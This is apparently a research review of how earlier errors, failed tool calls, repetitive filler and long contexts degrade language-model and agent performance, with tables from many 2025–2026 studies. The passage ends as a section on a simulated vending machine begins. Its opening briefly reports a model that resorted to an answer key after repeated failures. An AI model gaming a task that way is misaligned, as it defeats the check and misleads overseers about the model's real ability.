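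The cause of the rule-breaking is uncertain. Signals of frustration in the network's internal activity predicted it, but frustration in the model's wording did not. Artificially strengthening the signal for desperation did not increase rule-breaking, although the changes were small. The model may have treated the answer key as the only option left after seven failed attempts, which would not require anything resembling frustration.

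Gemma 3 27B responded strongly to both varied and identical rejections, so the effect does not require exact repetition. Neither study compares varied and identical rejections on the same tasks, so they do not show whether identical ones have a stronger effect.

Repeated feedback can also leave a model's answer unchanged. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in a single attempt and then told it to try again after each wrong answer. On about 70 per cent of the problems it failed, it gave the same answer five times.

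The model may repeat an answer because it strongly favours it, rather than because it is copying from the context. An answer with a probability of 0.93 on every attempt will appear five times in a row about 70 per cent of the time (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70), even in five separate conversations. Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that training on single attempts concentrates the probability on fewer answers. When they included "try again" in the training and penalised repeated answers, success over several turns rose by up to 14 per cent. Whether the model makes a new attempt or repeats its mistake after this message can therefore depend on how it was trained to respond.

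## Experiments that plant errors and failed actions in the history

To test whether a model's earlier errors cause its later ones, researchers edit the conversation history. They change past answers or add failed actions, leave the rest unchanged, and measure what the model does next.

### Running sums with rewritten histories

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task that is easy at every step. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user gives one word, and the model adds the word's number to a running total and gives the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct answers are 88 and then 57.

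All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Models made very few errors when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two, so most of the difficulty lies in keeping the running total from turn to turn.

A long task is likely to contain an error even if the model never gets worse. If it gets each turn right with a constant probability *p*, half of its runs are still free of errors after

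$$H=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

turns, which is 69 for a *p* of 0.99 and 693 for 0.999. But Sinha and colleagues found that *p* itself fell as the conversation went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model had updated its previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right, so one early slip does not make every later turn wrong.

The decline could occur because the context grows longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them was wrong. When the history is entirely correct, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length. Adding errors doesn't change the number of turns, so any further drop must come from the errors.

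Accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level even when the history contained only correct answers. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

Larger models handled long histories better, but not errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models are better at producing a likely continuation, and after many wrong sums another wrong sum is likely. The planted turns resemble many-shot steering prompts, except that the examples demonstrate incorrect addition.

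This is strong evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because only the past answers changed. The reason is less clear. After a planted error, the last stated total differs from the true one, so the next answer also depends on which total the model builds on. This ambiguity may account for some of the lost accuracy.

### How far reasoning protects a model

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models no longer self-conditioned, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the text. The harness also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may lead the model to reason about each turn afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

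Gemma 3 models asked to think step by step still made more mistakes after a history with more mistakes. Telling models to recheck the previous total at every turn helped the Gemma models at first, but the longer answers filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models improved very little with rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

Deleting old turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B lasted longer without an error when the harness kept only the most recent turns, and a smaller window helped more. Deleting turns shortens the context as well as removing mistakes, so this result alone doesn't show which change helped. The method also suits this task unusually well, because the model needs only the last total from the history. An agent that made an important decision in its third turn would lose that decision once the turn was deleted.

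In a separate test, the models received all the words in a single turn. GPT-5 could process 2,176 words with an accuracy of at least 80 per cent, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four. The test doesn't measure self-conditioning, since a single turn contains no earlier answers.

On harder problems, reasoning models remain vulnerable to errors in the context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 13 moderately hard problems from AIME 2025, with 16 answers per problem.

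| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 82 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94 | 90 | 92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67 | 55 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55 | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52 | 19 | 21 |

The small drops for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are weak evidence because the test had so few problems. The large drops for the open models recurred on most of the other tests, including science questions and number puzzles. Correct drafts generally improved the answers, so the extra text itself did not cause the drops.

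Telling the models that the draft was wrong, and warning them not to copy the answer, did not restore their accuracy. Cheng and colleagues also studied the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to it in structure than solutions written from scratch, so the models reused part of the approach as well as the wording.

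The model recovered much of the loss when it filtered the drafts first, keeping only the steps it judged correct and useful. On graduate-level science questions, filtering raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 17 to 44 per cent, compared with 47 per cent with no draft. Training this model to start over after finding an error raised its AIME 2024 score from 18 to 41 per cent, compared with 52 per cent with no draft, but made it worse at using correct drafts.

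A whole history of wrong sums thus had no effect on the Qwen3 family, but a single wrong solution made its performance worse. One explanation is that a reasoning model can easily recalculate a sum from the listed words, but on a contest problem it may not be able to find a better approach than the one in the draft.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted the same wrong answer several times in the conversation history. The user asks a question, the assistant answers it wrongly, and this exchange repeats before the user asks the question one last time. In three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, performance fell by at least another 14 per cent as the number of planted mistakes rose from one to five. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did 38 to 40 per cent worse on mathematics and coding when the context contained mistakes.

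In this design, the answer's wording and its error repeat together, so either could be the cause. Training with planted mistakes can reduce the harm. When Nam and colleagues added such mistakes to reinforcement learning, the models did 43 to 60 per cent better in bad contexts than after the same training without the mistakes.

### What a failed call adds to the context

Most harnesses keep a failed tool call and its error message in the transcript so that the model can avoid repeating the mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether this helps, using six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models that usually run long agent tasks are far larger, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them.

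Each test item stops an agent's transcript just before a decision. The harness then adds a call that fails, for instance because it lacks a required argument or uses the wrong name for a tool. If *C* is the context before the call, *a* the failed call and *o* the error message, the corrective gain is

$$G=\ln P(a\mid C)-\ln P(a\mid C,a,o)$$

*G* is positive if the record makes the failed call less likely. For example, if the probability of the call fell from 0.2 to 0.05, *G* would be ln 4, or about 1.4. A rise from 0.05 to 0.2 would give a *G* of about −1.4.

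*G* was negative in all six models and averaged −17.4. The number is large because it sums the changes over every token of the call. The average per token was about −1.03, so the record made each token about 2.8 times as probable.

Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among these four, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Greedy decoding never produced the failed call before the attempt, but afterwards reproduced it exactly on 19 per cent of items on average. The rate was over 40 per cent in the two smallest models and zero in Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B.

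The record contains both the wording of the call and the news that it failed. To separate the two, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, $o_0$, which only confirms that the runtime received the call. The corrective gain then splits into two parts:

$$-G=\underbrace{\ln\frac{P(a\mid C,a,o_0)}{P(a\mid C)}}_{\text{copying}}+\underbrace{\ln\frac{P(a\mid C,a,o)}{P(a\mid C,a,o_0)}}_{\text{meaning}}$$

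Copying accounted for 83 per cent of the total. The contribution from meaning was small but also positive, so the error message made the failed call slightly more likely, possibly by naming the tool and the argument again. In a second set of tests, where three of the models had to repair Python programs, real error messages slightly discouraged repetition, but the effect of copying was typically about 61 times as strong.

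A false report that the call had succeeded gave almost the same result as the true report of failure. On average, the log-probability of repeating the call was 0.8 higher after the failure. These models therefore reacted mainly to the call's presence and hardly at all to its reported outcome. Induction heads are a plausible cause of this copying, but the study did not examine the models' internals.

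Gumaan also made other changes to the record. The table shows the average change, compared with the usual record, in the log-probability of repeating the call for the two models tested with these changes.

| Change to the record | Effect on repeating the call |
|---|---|
| Error message gives a hint about the correction | −0.2 |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.1 |
| Error message quotes the failed call | +0.7 |
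| The same call has failed twice | +3.3 |
| The same call has failed three times | +4.0 |
| A different failed call takes its place | −13.7 |
| A description of the error replaces the call | −16.4 |
| "[attempt 1 failed]" replaces the call and message | −18.6 |

The effects of the hint and the instruction are too small to distinguish from zero. A second copy of the failed attempt adds much less than the first, and a third adds only 0.7 more, which resembles the flattening curves for repeated sentences. The result for the different failed call shows that failure in general is not the main problem. That call shares most of its tokens with the original, so the comparison probably understates the importance of the exact wording.

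### Six harnesses in free runs

These tests used a failed call chosen in advance. Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own actions on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps. The table compares six harnesses, and all figures are percentages.

| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failed call | Runs ending in a loop |
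|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 42 | 31 | 29 |
| Keeps both, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58 | 24 | 17 |
| Replaces the call with a description of the error | 33 | 16 | 8 |
| Keeps both, but the sampler blocks failed calls | 42 | 8 | 12 |
| Uses the description and the block | 33 | 7 | 4 |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 33 | 80 | 67 |

Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repetition, because it restores the context that produced the failed call, and greedy decoding then produces the same call again. Almost every unsolved run probably got stuck this way, since a third of the runs succeeded and two thirds ended in a loop. A run that first fails at its second step and repeats the call through the sixth has four repeats among five failures, or 80 per cent.

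Blocking failed calls in the sampler reduced repetition more than any other single change, but the model solved no additional tasks. In one run, it kept its wrong call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, which changed the string without correcting the mistake. The model also wrote ordinary prose where a call was needed in 18 per cent of its actions, and no change to the transcript is likely to fix that.

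The instruction not to repeat calls raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, but its effect on repetition could be due to chance. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for this. With the description, the success rate fell from 42 to 33 per cent, a difference of only two tasks, so this experiment is better evidence about loops than about success.

### When a clean retry helps

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends exactly what worked worst in these runs, which is to clear the context before every retry. The argument rests on a simple model. An agent succeeds at its first attempt with probability $p_0$. A failed attempt left in the context lowers the chance to $p_1$ for every later attempt, so the probability of success within *K* attempts is

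$$1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

If clearing the context restores the chance of success to $p_0$, a clean retry must be better, and Yang calls it "always beneficial". This conclusion assumes that each clean retry is a new, independent draw. The assumption is false under greedy decoding, because a clean retry repeats the first attempt exactly.

Yang supports the model with results from Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1 per cent of a set of real software problems on the first attempt and 81.2 per cent within three. If the attempts had been independent, three would have solved 98.6 per cent. The model fits these results if $p_1$, the chance of success after a failed attempt, is 11.3 per cent. For a task of eight steps, this means a failure raises the error rate per step by a factor of 7.1.

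The fit does not test the model, because Yang calculated $p_1$ from the same 81.2 per cent that the model reproduces. Nobody edited the agent's context either, so differences in difficulty between problems could produce the same figures without any harm from earlier attempts. If the agent always solved 72 per cent of the problems, never solved 14 per cent, and had a 30 per cent chance at each attempt on the other 14 per cent, it would solve 76.2 per cent at the first attempt and 81.2 per cent within three.

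Yang also tested two agents that did start afresh each time. One, USEagent, solved 33.2 per cent of its problems at the first attempt and 49.5 per cent within five, whereas five independent attempts would have solved 86.7 per cent. This gap is more than twice Verdent's. Yang attributes it to the difficulty of the problems, which could also explain Verdent's gap.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) provides a direct comparison. Three Qwen2.5-Coder models attempted 378 short programming tasks, with up to eight retries after a failure. The first attempt used greedy decoding, and retries used sampling at a temperature of 0.8. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

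| Contents of the retry prompt | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| The task, the failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| The task, the failed program and the test results | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the error first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

In this experiment, a clean retry worked clearly better than showing the failed program in the two smaller models, but made little difference in the largest. With the failed program in the prompt, 33 to 68 per cent of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14 per cent of clean retries. Including the test results had no measurable benefit over the bare notice. Verma also added two correct programs from other tasks to the original prompt. This made no measurable difference, so extra code alone does not explain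 the harm, but the experiment did not test unrelated incorrect programs.

Verma used sampling because greedy retries from a clean context had returned the same program every time, just as Gumaan found with tool calls. The two results are consistent, since a clean retry is useful only when the sampler can produce something different. Even with sampling, a model that gives the failed call a probability of 0.95 will repeat it in about 95 of 100 clean retries. With greedy decoding, the harness has to change the context in some other way, such as by adding a description of the error that leaves out the call.

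A clean retry also discards the error message. Losing it did no measurable harm on the programming tasks, where the prompt already described what the program should do. But an agent that learns from an error message that a service has moved to another port would need to keep that information.

### A planted error in a 400-step ledger

An agent can retry a failed action, but a wrong value that it carries forward may never cause a visible failure. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, studied such a value in a 400-step ledger. At each step, Qwen3-8B received a record with a short code, two numbers and a random string. It had to write the running count of records, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and the string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model used greedy decoding without reasoning, and its own answers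 stayed in the context.

The model made no counting errors in 20 undisturbed runs totaling 8,000 steps, but it got worse at recognizing duplicates. It mistook one new code for a duplicate before step 200 and 39 after, although both halves had about the same number of new codes.

Serval then changed one answer at around step 100 so that the counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, and 16 to 20 steps later it was still 10 too high. In another 20 runs, every message after the planted error included a reminder such as "last valid counter = 104". The model returned to the correct number within two steps in every run.

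The planted error persisted, but it did not make the model worse at counting. Each answer was still one higher than the last, so Sinha and colleagues would have scored these turns as correct updates. The instructions also required the model to carry the previous value forward. This failure differs from self-conditioning, although both begin with a wrong answer in the history.

### Added text and repeated reminders

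The counter was much more sensitive to added text. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs. The harness showed each block once and left it out of the history, so the blocks did not accumulate. A follow-up with 20 runs of 200 steps tested whether a reminder could prevent the miscounts.

| Text added to the messages | Runs with a counting error | Answers with a wrong count (%) |
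|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 | 37 |
| Block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 | 43 |
| Block, and one reminder after the first error | 15 | 21 |
| Block and a reminder at every step | 0 | 0 |

The comparison with neutral text shows that the reminder's effect came from more than the added tokens between the block and the record. A single reminder was unreliable. Of the 14 runs with enough steps left to judge, four stayed correct, four recovered and later failed again, and six never recovered for more than a few steps.

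The harness supplied the correct number, which is easy to arrange for a count of messages. In the polling example, the harness could add "check 212 of 400" to each status reply. But it may have no independent source for a value that depends on the model's own judgement.

Other additions that looked helpful did harm. A list of all codes seen so far cut errors in recognising duplicates to about a quarter, but the model then miscounted in all 20 runs. Restating the rules before each record was worse, though this was tested in only eight runs on one machine and four on another. The model made an error in recognising duplicates within 25 steps in every run, and it also miscounted in six of the eight runs on the first machine.

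Accumulated copies cannot explain the harm from restating the rules. The restated rules did not enter the history either, so the context never held more than the original rules and one repetition. The added text may instead make the current message look different from the earlier ones, making it harder for the model to continue the pattern of its answers. Serval suggests this explanation for the counter but did not confirm it. Restating instructions is not always harmful, since reminders of a goal reduced drift in the conversations that Dongre and colleagues studied.

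### Repeated wording, repeated errors and added text

These experiments change different properties of the history, and some change several at once.

| Edit to the history | Repeats exact wording | Adds an error | Adds text |
|---|---|---|---|
| More wrong sums among past answers | No | Yes | No |
| The same wrong answer in one to five turns | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tool call with a neutral reply | No, but allows copying | Yes, but does not report it | Yes |
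| A counter raised by 10 | No | Yes | No |
| An irrelevant block before each record | No | No | Yes |

The rewritten sums are the clearest evidence that errors do harm even when they are not repeated exactly and add no length. The neutral reply is the clearest evidence that wording can make an action more likely whatever its outcome, but only in very small models. The irrelevant blocks show that added text can disturb a stored value even when it contains no mistake about that value.

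The polling agent's 300 checks contain no errors, so copying is a reason to expect a failure at check 301, but self-conditioning is not. If the first call had contained the wrong job number, both could contribute to a failure.

None of these studies varied wording and correctness separately over hundreds of actions. A test could do this by giving the agent a history of 300 checks, with either the right or the wrong job number and either identical or varied wording of the same length. If the agent missed "ready" more often after identical checks with the right number than after varied checks with the right number, repeated wording would be the cause. If it made new kinds of mistakes only after checks with the wrong number, the cause would be self-conditioning.

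## Long-context tests with repeated or near-identical filler

Language models perform worse as inputs get longer, an effect called context rot. A test can separate this effect from that of repetition only if it compares repeated filler with varied filler of the same length. Few long-context tests do this, and in some of the best known, longer inputs also contain more copies of the filler.

### Copying a long run of one word

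In the most repetitive test, from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the model has to reproduce exactly a long run of one word with a single different word in it, such as one "apples" among many copies of "apple". Chroma sells retrieval software, which selects short passages for a model to read, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts are unreliable. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

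Chroma used seven word pairs and twelve text lengths, from 25 to 10,000 words. It tested the different word at every possible position in texts of up to 100 words, and at about 100 evenly spaced positions in longer texts. The temperature was 0, with reasoning off or at its minimum. Chroma based the score on the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the output into the original text.

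All the models did worse as the text got longer. They placed the different word most accurately when it came near the start, especially in long texts. This may be because a model has to count the copies it writes, and it must write 19 before a different word at position 20 but 4,999 before one at position 5,000. Barbero and colleagues proved that each additional copy changes the model's final representation less as a run grows.

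The four model families made different errors:

| Family | Errors |
|---|---|
| Claude | Often repeated the word until the output limit; Opus 4 declined 2.89 per cent of the tasks, sometimes citing copyright |
| GPT | GPT-4.1 refused 2.55 per cent of the tasks, typically from about 2,500 words; GPT-4.1 mini wrote doubled words such as "Golden Golden" |
| Gemini | Wrote words that were not in the input, typically from 500 to 750 words |
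| Qwen | Qwen3-8B did not attempt 4.21 per cent of the tasks and wrote unrelated text from about 5,000 words |

In one case, Qwen3-8B had to copy 5,000 words, nearly all of them "golden". It wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach, then repeated those sentences. This looks like repeated-token divergence, but Chroma did not examine the model's internals. GPT-4 Turbo wrote too many copies for texts of 50 to 250 words, about the right number for 500 words, and too few for longer texts, so more copies in the input did not always make a model repeat for longer.

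The test cannot show whether repetition caused these errors. The number of copies, the input length and the output length all increase together, and Chroma did not ask the models to copy 10,000 varied words for comparison.

Another of Chroma's experiments kept the length fixed. The models had to find a fact in a collection of essays or papers, and all 18 did better on average when the sentences around the fact were in random order. The order of the filler sentences therefore affects performance, as does the filler's length, but this filler was not repetitive.

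### Whitespace and hidden tokens

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of input length. They put the information needed to solve a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. The problems included school mathematics, programming, sums of three variables and MMLU's multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

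With essays as filler, the models could usually still find the information. Llama-3.1-8B recited it word for word in 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems padded to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy was 24.2 points lower than without filler.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with spaces, which they expected to distract the models least. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still lost at least 7 points on every task, and Llama lost 48 points on the sums. Scores still fell when the information was placed right before the question, by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

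The same amount of whitespace affected commercial models very differently. On MMLU, GPT-4o lost 1 point and Gemini 2.0 lost 4, but a Claude Sonnet model lost 68. Gemini's score in school mathematics rose by 6 points. This range suggests that the whitespace itself, and not just the length, affects some models.

In a third version, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the two open models could not attend to it, but kept its positions. The question therefore still came 30,000 positions after the information. Accuracy fell by 8 to 50 points, depending on the model and task, and Du and colleagues concluded that length alone harms performance.

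Filling a context with whitespace or hidden tokens does not isolate the effect of length. A context with 30,000 space tokens is an extreme case of repetition, because one token fills almost all of it. Hidden tokens avoid the repetition, but they leave a gap between token positions, which a model does not encounter in ordinary text.

### Visible text as a control for length

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested whether masking, a way of hiding tokens, is a fair control for length. The text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. The filler was random numbers, random words or one sentence repeated throughout.

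With 32,000 tokens of visible filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 96 to 99 per cent of cases. When Liu hid the filler but kept its positions, accuracy fell to between 48 and 54 per cent, so the gap in positions did far more harm than the filler text. The effect was much smaller in Qwen2.5-0.5B, so it depends on the model.

This experiment also compares repeated and varied filler directly. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored between 96 and 100 per cent with all three kinds of filler at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Repeating one sentence did not measurably lower accuracy, although a task this easy might not reveal a small effect.

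Whitespace had a different effect on MMLU. The table gives Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy with inputs of 4,096 tokens, compared with no filler.

| Filler | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1 |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5 |
| Hidden text | 53.9 |
| Whitespace | 36.0 |

The whitespace did no such harm at 2,048 tokens. Liu did not investigate the cause. A long run of a single token might create attention sinks, or the training data might have contained too few long stretches of whitespace. If accuracy fell just as far when the spaces were replaced with copies of an ordinary word, the run of identical tokens would be the more likely cause.

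Liu also repeated the masking test on MMLU with two larger models and found losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 hidden tokens. The losses that Du and colleagues measured are therefore reproducible, even if length is not their cause. But Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so length may still harm tasks that require more than finding a fact.

### Repeated and varied filler at the same length

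In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) compared repeated and varied filler on harder questions and in longer contexts. The answer was in one passage among many. The other passages either repeated a few simple statements, such as "The grass is green," or were unrelated passages from Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, with 200 questions per setting. HotpotQA is the hardest of these question sets because it requires combining several facts.

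| Model and question set | Repeated filler, 4,000 → 128,000 | Varied filler, 4,000 → 128,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Natural Questions | 76.0 → 55.5 | 75.0 → 30.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HotpotQA | 64.5 → 51.0 | 53.5 → 26.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 89.0 → 87.0 | 88.5 → 82.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 96.0 → 92.0 | 96.0 → 92.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 86.5 → 70.0 | 80.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 84.5 → 68.0 | 78.5 → 44.5 |
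| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 89.0 → 81.0 | 88.5 → 42.5 |

At 128,000 tokens, the repeated filler contained about a thousand nearly identical passages, yet it usually lowered accuracy less than varied text did. Accuracy still fell as the repeated filler grew, which could be due to the length or the number of copies.

The comparison does not prove that repetition is harmless, because the two fillers also differ in content. Wikipedia passages resemble the passage with the answer more than statements about green grass do, so the repeated filler could have been easier to ignore even if repetition did some harm. A fairer test would compare a context filled with a thousand copies of one Wikipedia passage to one filled with a thousand different passages.

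### Competition between similar passages

A passage that resembles the answer competes with it for attention. Gao and colleagues measured this competition in the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that find relevant passages. They compared the repeated filler with passages that were related to the question but did not contain the answer. The related passages had attention scores that were higher by 5.83 on average. Each of their tokens therefore counted e^5.83, or about 340 times, as much as a filler token. If a tenth of the filler consists of related passages, they receive this share of the attention that goes to the filler as a whole:

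$$\frac{0.1\times 340}{0.1\times 340+0.9}\approx 97\%$$

The first few related passages should therefore cause most of the drop in accuracy. On Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 87.0 to 72.5 per cent when related passages replaced a tenth of the repeated filler. When they replaced all of it, accuracy fell only a further 10.5 points, to 62.0 per cent.

Gao and colleagues also found an effect of length. They started with 131,000 tokens, a fifth of them in related passages, and removed only unrelated passages until 47,000 tokens remained. Accuracy improved about as much as when they removed related passages from a text made up mostly of related passages. Competition from related text cannot explain the improvement in the first test, because the amount of related text stayed the same, though the unrelated passages may also have competed a little.

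In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 20 passages of 50 words, one of which contained the answer. They varied how many of the other passages were closely related to the question and kept the total length almost the same. In one version, all 19 were closely related. In the other, four were closely related and 15 were unrelated. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

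| Passages given to the model | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer passage only | 52.5 | 51.5 |
| Answer passage and 19 related | 24.5 | 22.0 |
| Answer passage, 4 related and 15 unrelated | 30.5 | 26.5 |

Replacing the 15 passages recovered about a fifth of Phi-2's loss and less of Qwen's, though Qwen's gain could be due to chance. The remaining loss may not come from length, because four related passages were still there and Gao and colleagues found that a few can cause most of the loss. With 80-word passages, Qwen's share of exactly correct answers did not improve.

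Liu tested closer competition by filling the context with other statements about secret codes. Statements giving codes for other things barely reduced accuracy, but statements giving the river a second code reduced it from at least 97 per cent to between 25 and 52 per cent, depending on the model. This is weak evidence of a fault in the models, because nothing in the text indicates which code is right, and a person would also have to guess.

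In Liu's 126,473 trials on five models, attention to the statement with the expected code explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in the loss, while length explained only 2 to 8 per cent. Liu did not alter the attention, so these figures show that attention predicts the loss but not that it causes it.

### Values that change many times

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) avoided this ambiguity by always asking for the latest value. Their text contains a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "tools: ruler" and later "tools: hammer". At the end, the model has to give the last word for each category, such as "hammer" for tools. They finished the experiments in May 2025, so the models they tested are also old.

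As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling. At 400 updates, the largest models still gave many correct answers, while all but one of the medium-sized models scored zero.

With few updates, the models' wrong answers tended to be values from just before the last one. As the number of updates grew, the models gave much older values, and eventually words that had never appeared in the text.

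To rule out length as the cause, Wang and Sun kept the text the same length and varied how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two categories but less than 5 per cent of the time with all 46, so length alone did not explain the errors. The comparison does not isolate the effect of old values either, because each category had the same number of them in both cases. It shows that the task becomes much harder when a model has to keep track of more values.

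Telling a model to forget the earlier updates to a category raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and the wrong answers then clustered around the values just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got much better results by inserting a fake exchange 120 updates before the end, containing a question about the current values, an invented answer and a new request to track the values that followed. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45. The model may have treated everything before the exchange as a finished task.

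The agent that polls a server has an easier task in one respect, because it tracks only one status. Its old values are also identical, 300 copies of "pending" instead of 300 different words. Wang and Sun did not test identical old values, which might be easier to ignore because they contain less information, or harder because they all repeat the same wrong answer.

### Finding one of several similar requests

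Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) tests whether a model can tell similar parts of a long conversation apart. For example, a user might ask for a poem about otters eight times and receive a different poem each time, and the model then has to reproduce the fifth. The number of competing requests stays at eight as the conversation gets longer, so the test can show an effect of length.

Scores on the eight-request version rose quickly in 2026. The first three results in the table come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), published in March, and the last two from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September. The Gemini and Claude scores are for one million tokens, and the others are for the ranges shown.

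| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens (%) | 512,000–1 million tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost 18 points in the longer range, although the number of competing requests was the same. GPT-6 Astra lost less than 4. Simon Willison, who blogs about AI, suggests that OpenAI may have overcome one of the persistent problems with long contexts.

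These scores give reason to doubt that the best current models still fail as 2025 models did. But eight similar requests are far fewer than the hundreds of old values per category in Wang and Sun's test, so a model could do well on MRCR and still confuse values that change 400 times.

### Repetition, length and similarity

The comparisons differ in what they change, and therefore in what they can show.

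| Comparison | What changes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of 25 to 10,000 words | Copies, input length and output length | That long repetitive copying fails, but not why |
| Whitespace or no filler | Length and repetition | Their combined effect |
| Hidden tokens or no filler | Distance between positions | The effect of a gap in positions |
| One repeated sentence or random words | Repetition and wording | The effect of repetition on an easy retrieval task |
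| Repeated statements or Wikipedia passages | Repetition and similarity to the answer | That repeated filler can be easier to ignore |
| Related or unrelated passages | Similarity to the question | The effect of competition |
| Eight similar requests in a longer conversation | Length and the other messages | The effect of a longer conversation |

Only the fourth and fifth comparisons test repeated sentences against varied text of the same length, and neither showed extra harm from repetition. There is stronger evidence that filler does harm when it resembles an answer. Neither length nor similarity explains the effect of whitespace well, since neutral text of the same length was almost harmless and spaces do not resemble an answer.

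For the polling agent, this makes the form of the replies more important than their number. In the tests by Liu and by Gao and colleagues, the answer looked different from the repeated filler around it. The reply "ready" looks almost the same as the 300 "pending" replies before it and concerns the same job, though it has the advantage of being the latest message. None of these tests combines hundreds of identical old values with one new value at the end.

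## Observed loops in long-running agents and the remedies tried

Most detailed accounts of agents stuck in loops describe models that developers have since replaced. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, report that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Failures from early 2025 are therefore weak evidence of how often current agents break down, but their transcripts still show how a long run can go wrong.

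### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and collect the cash, while a second agent did the physical work, such as filling the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. It could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes in separate databases.

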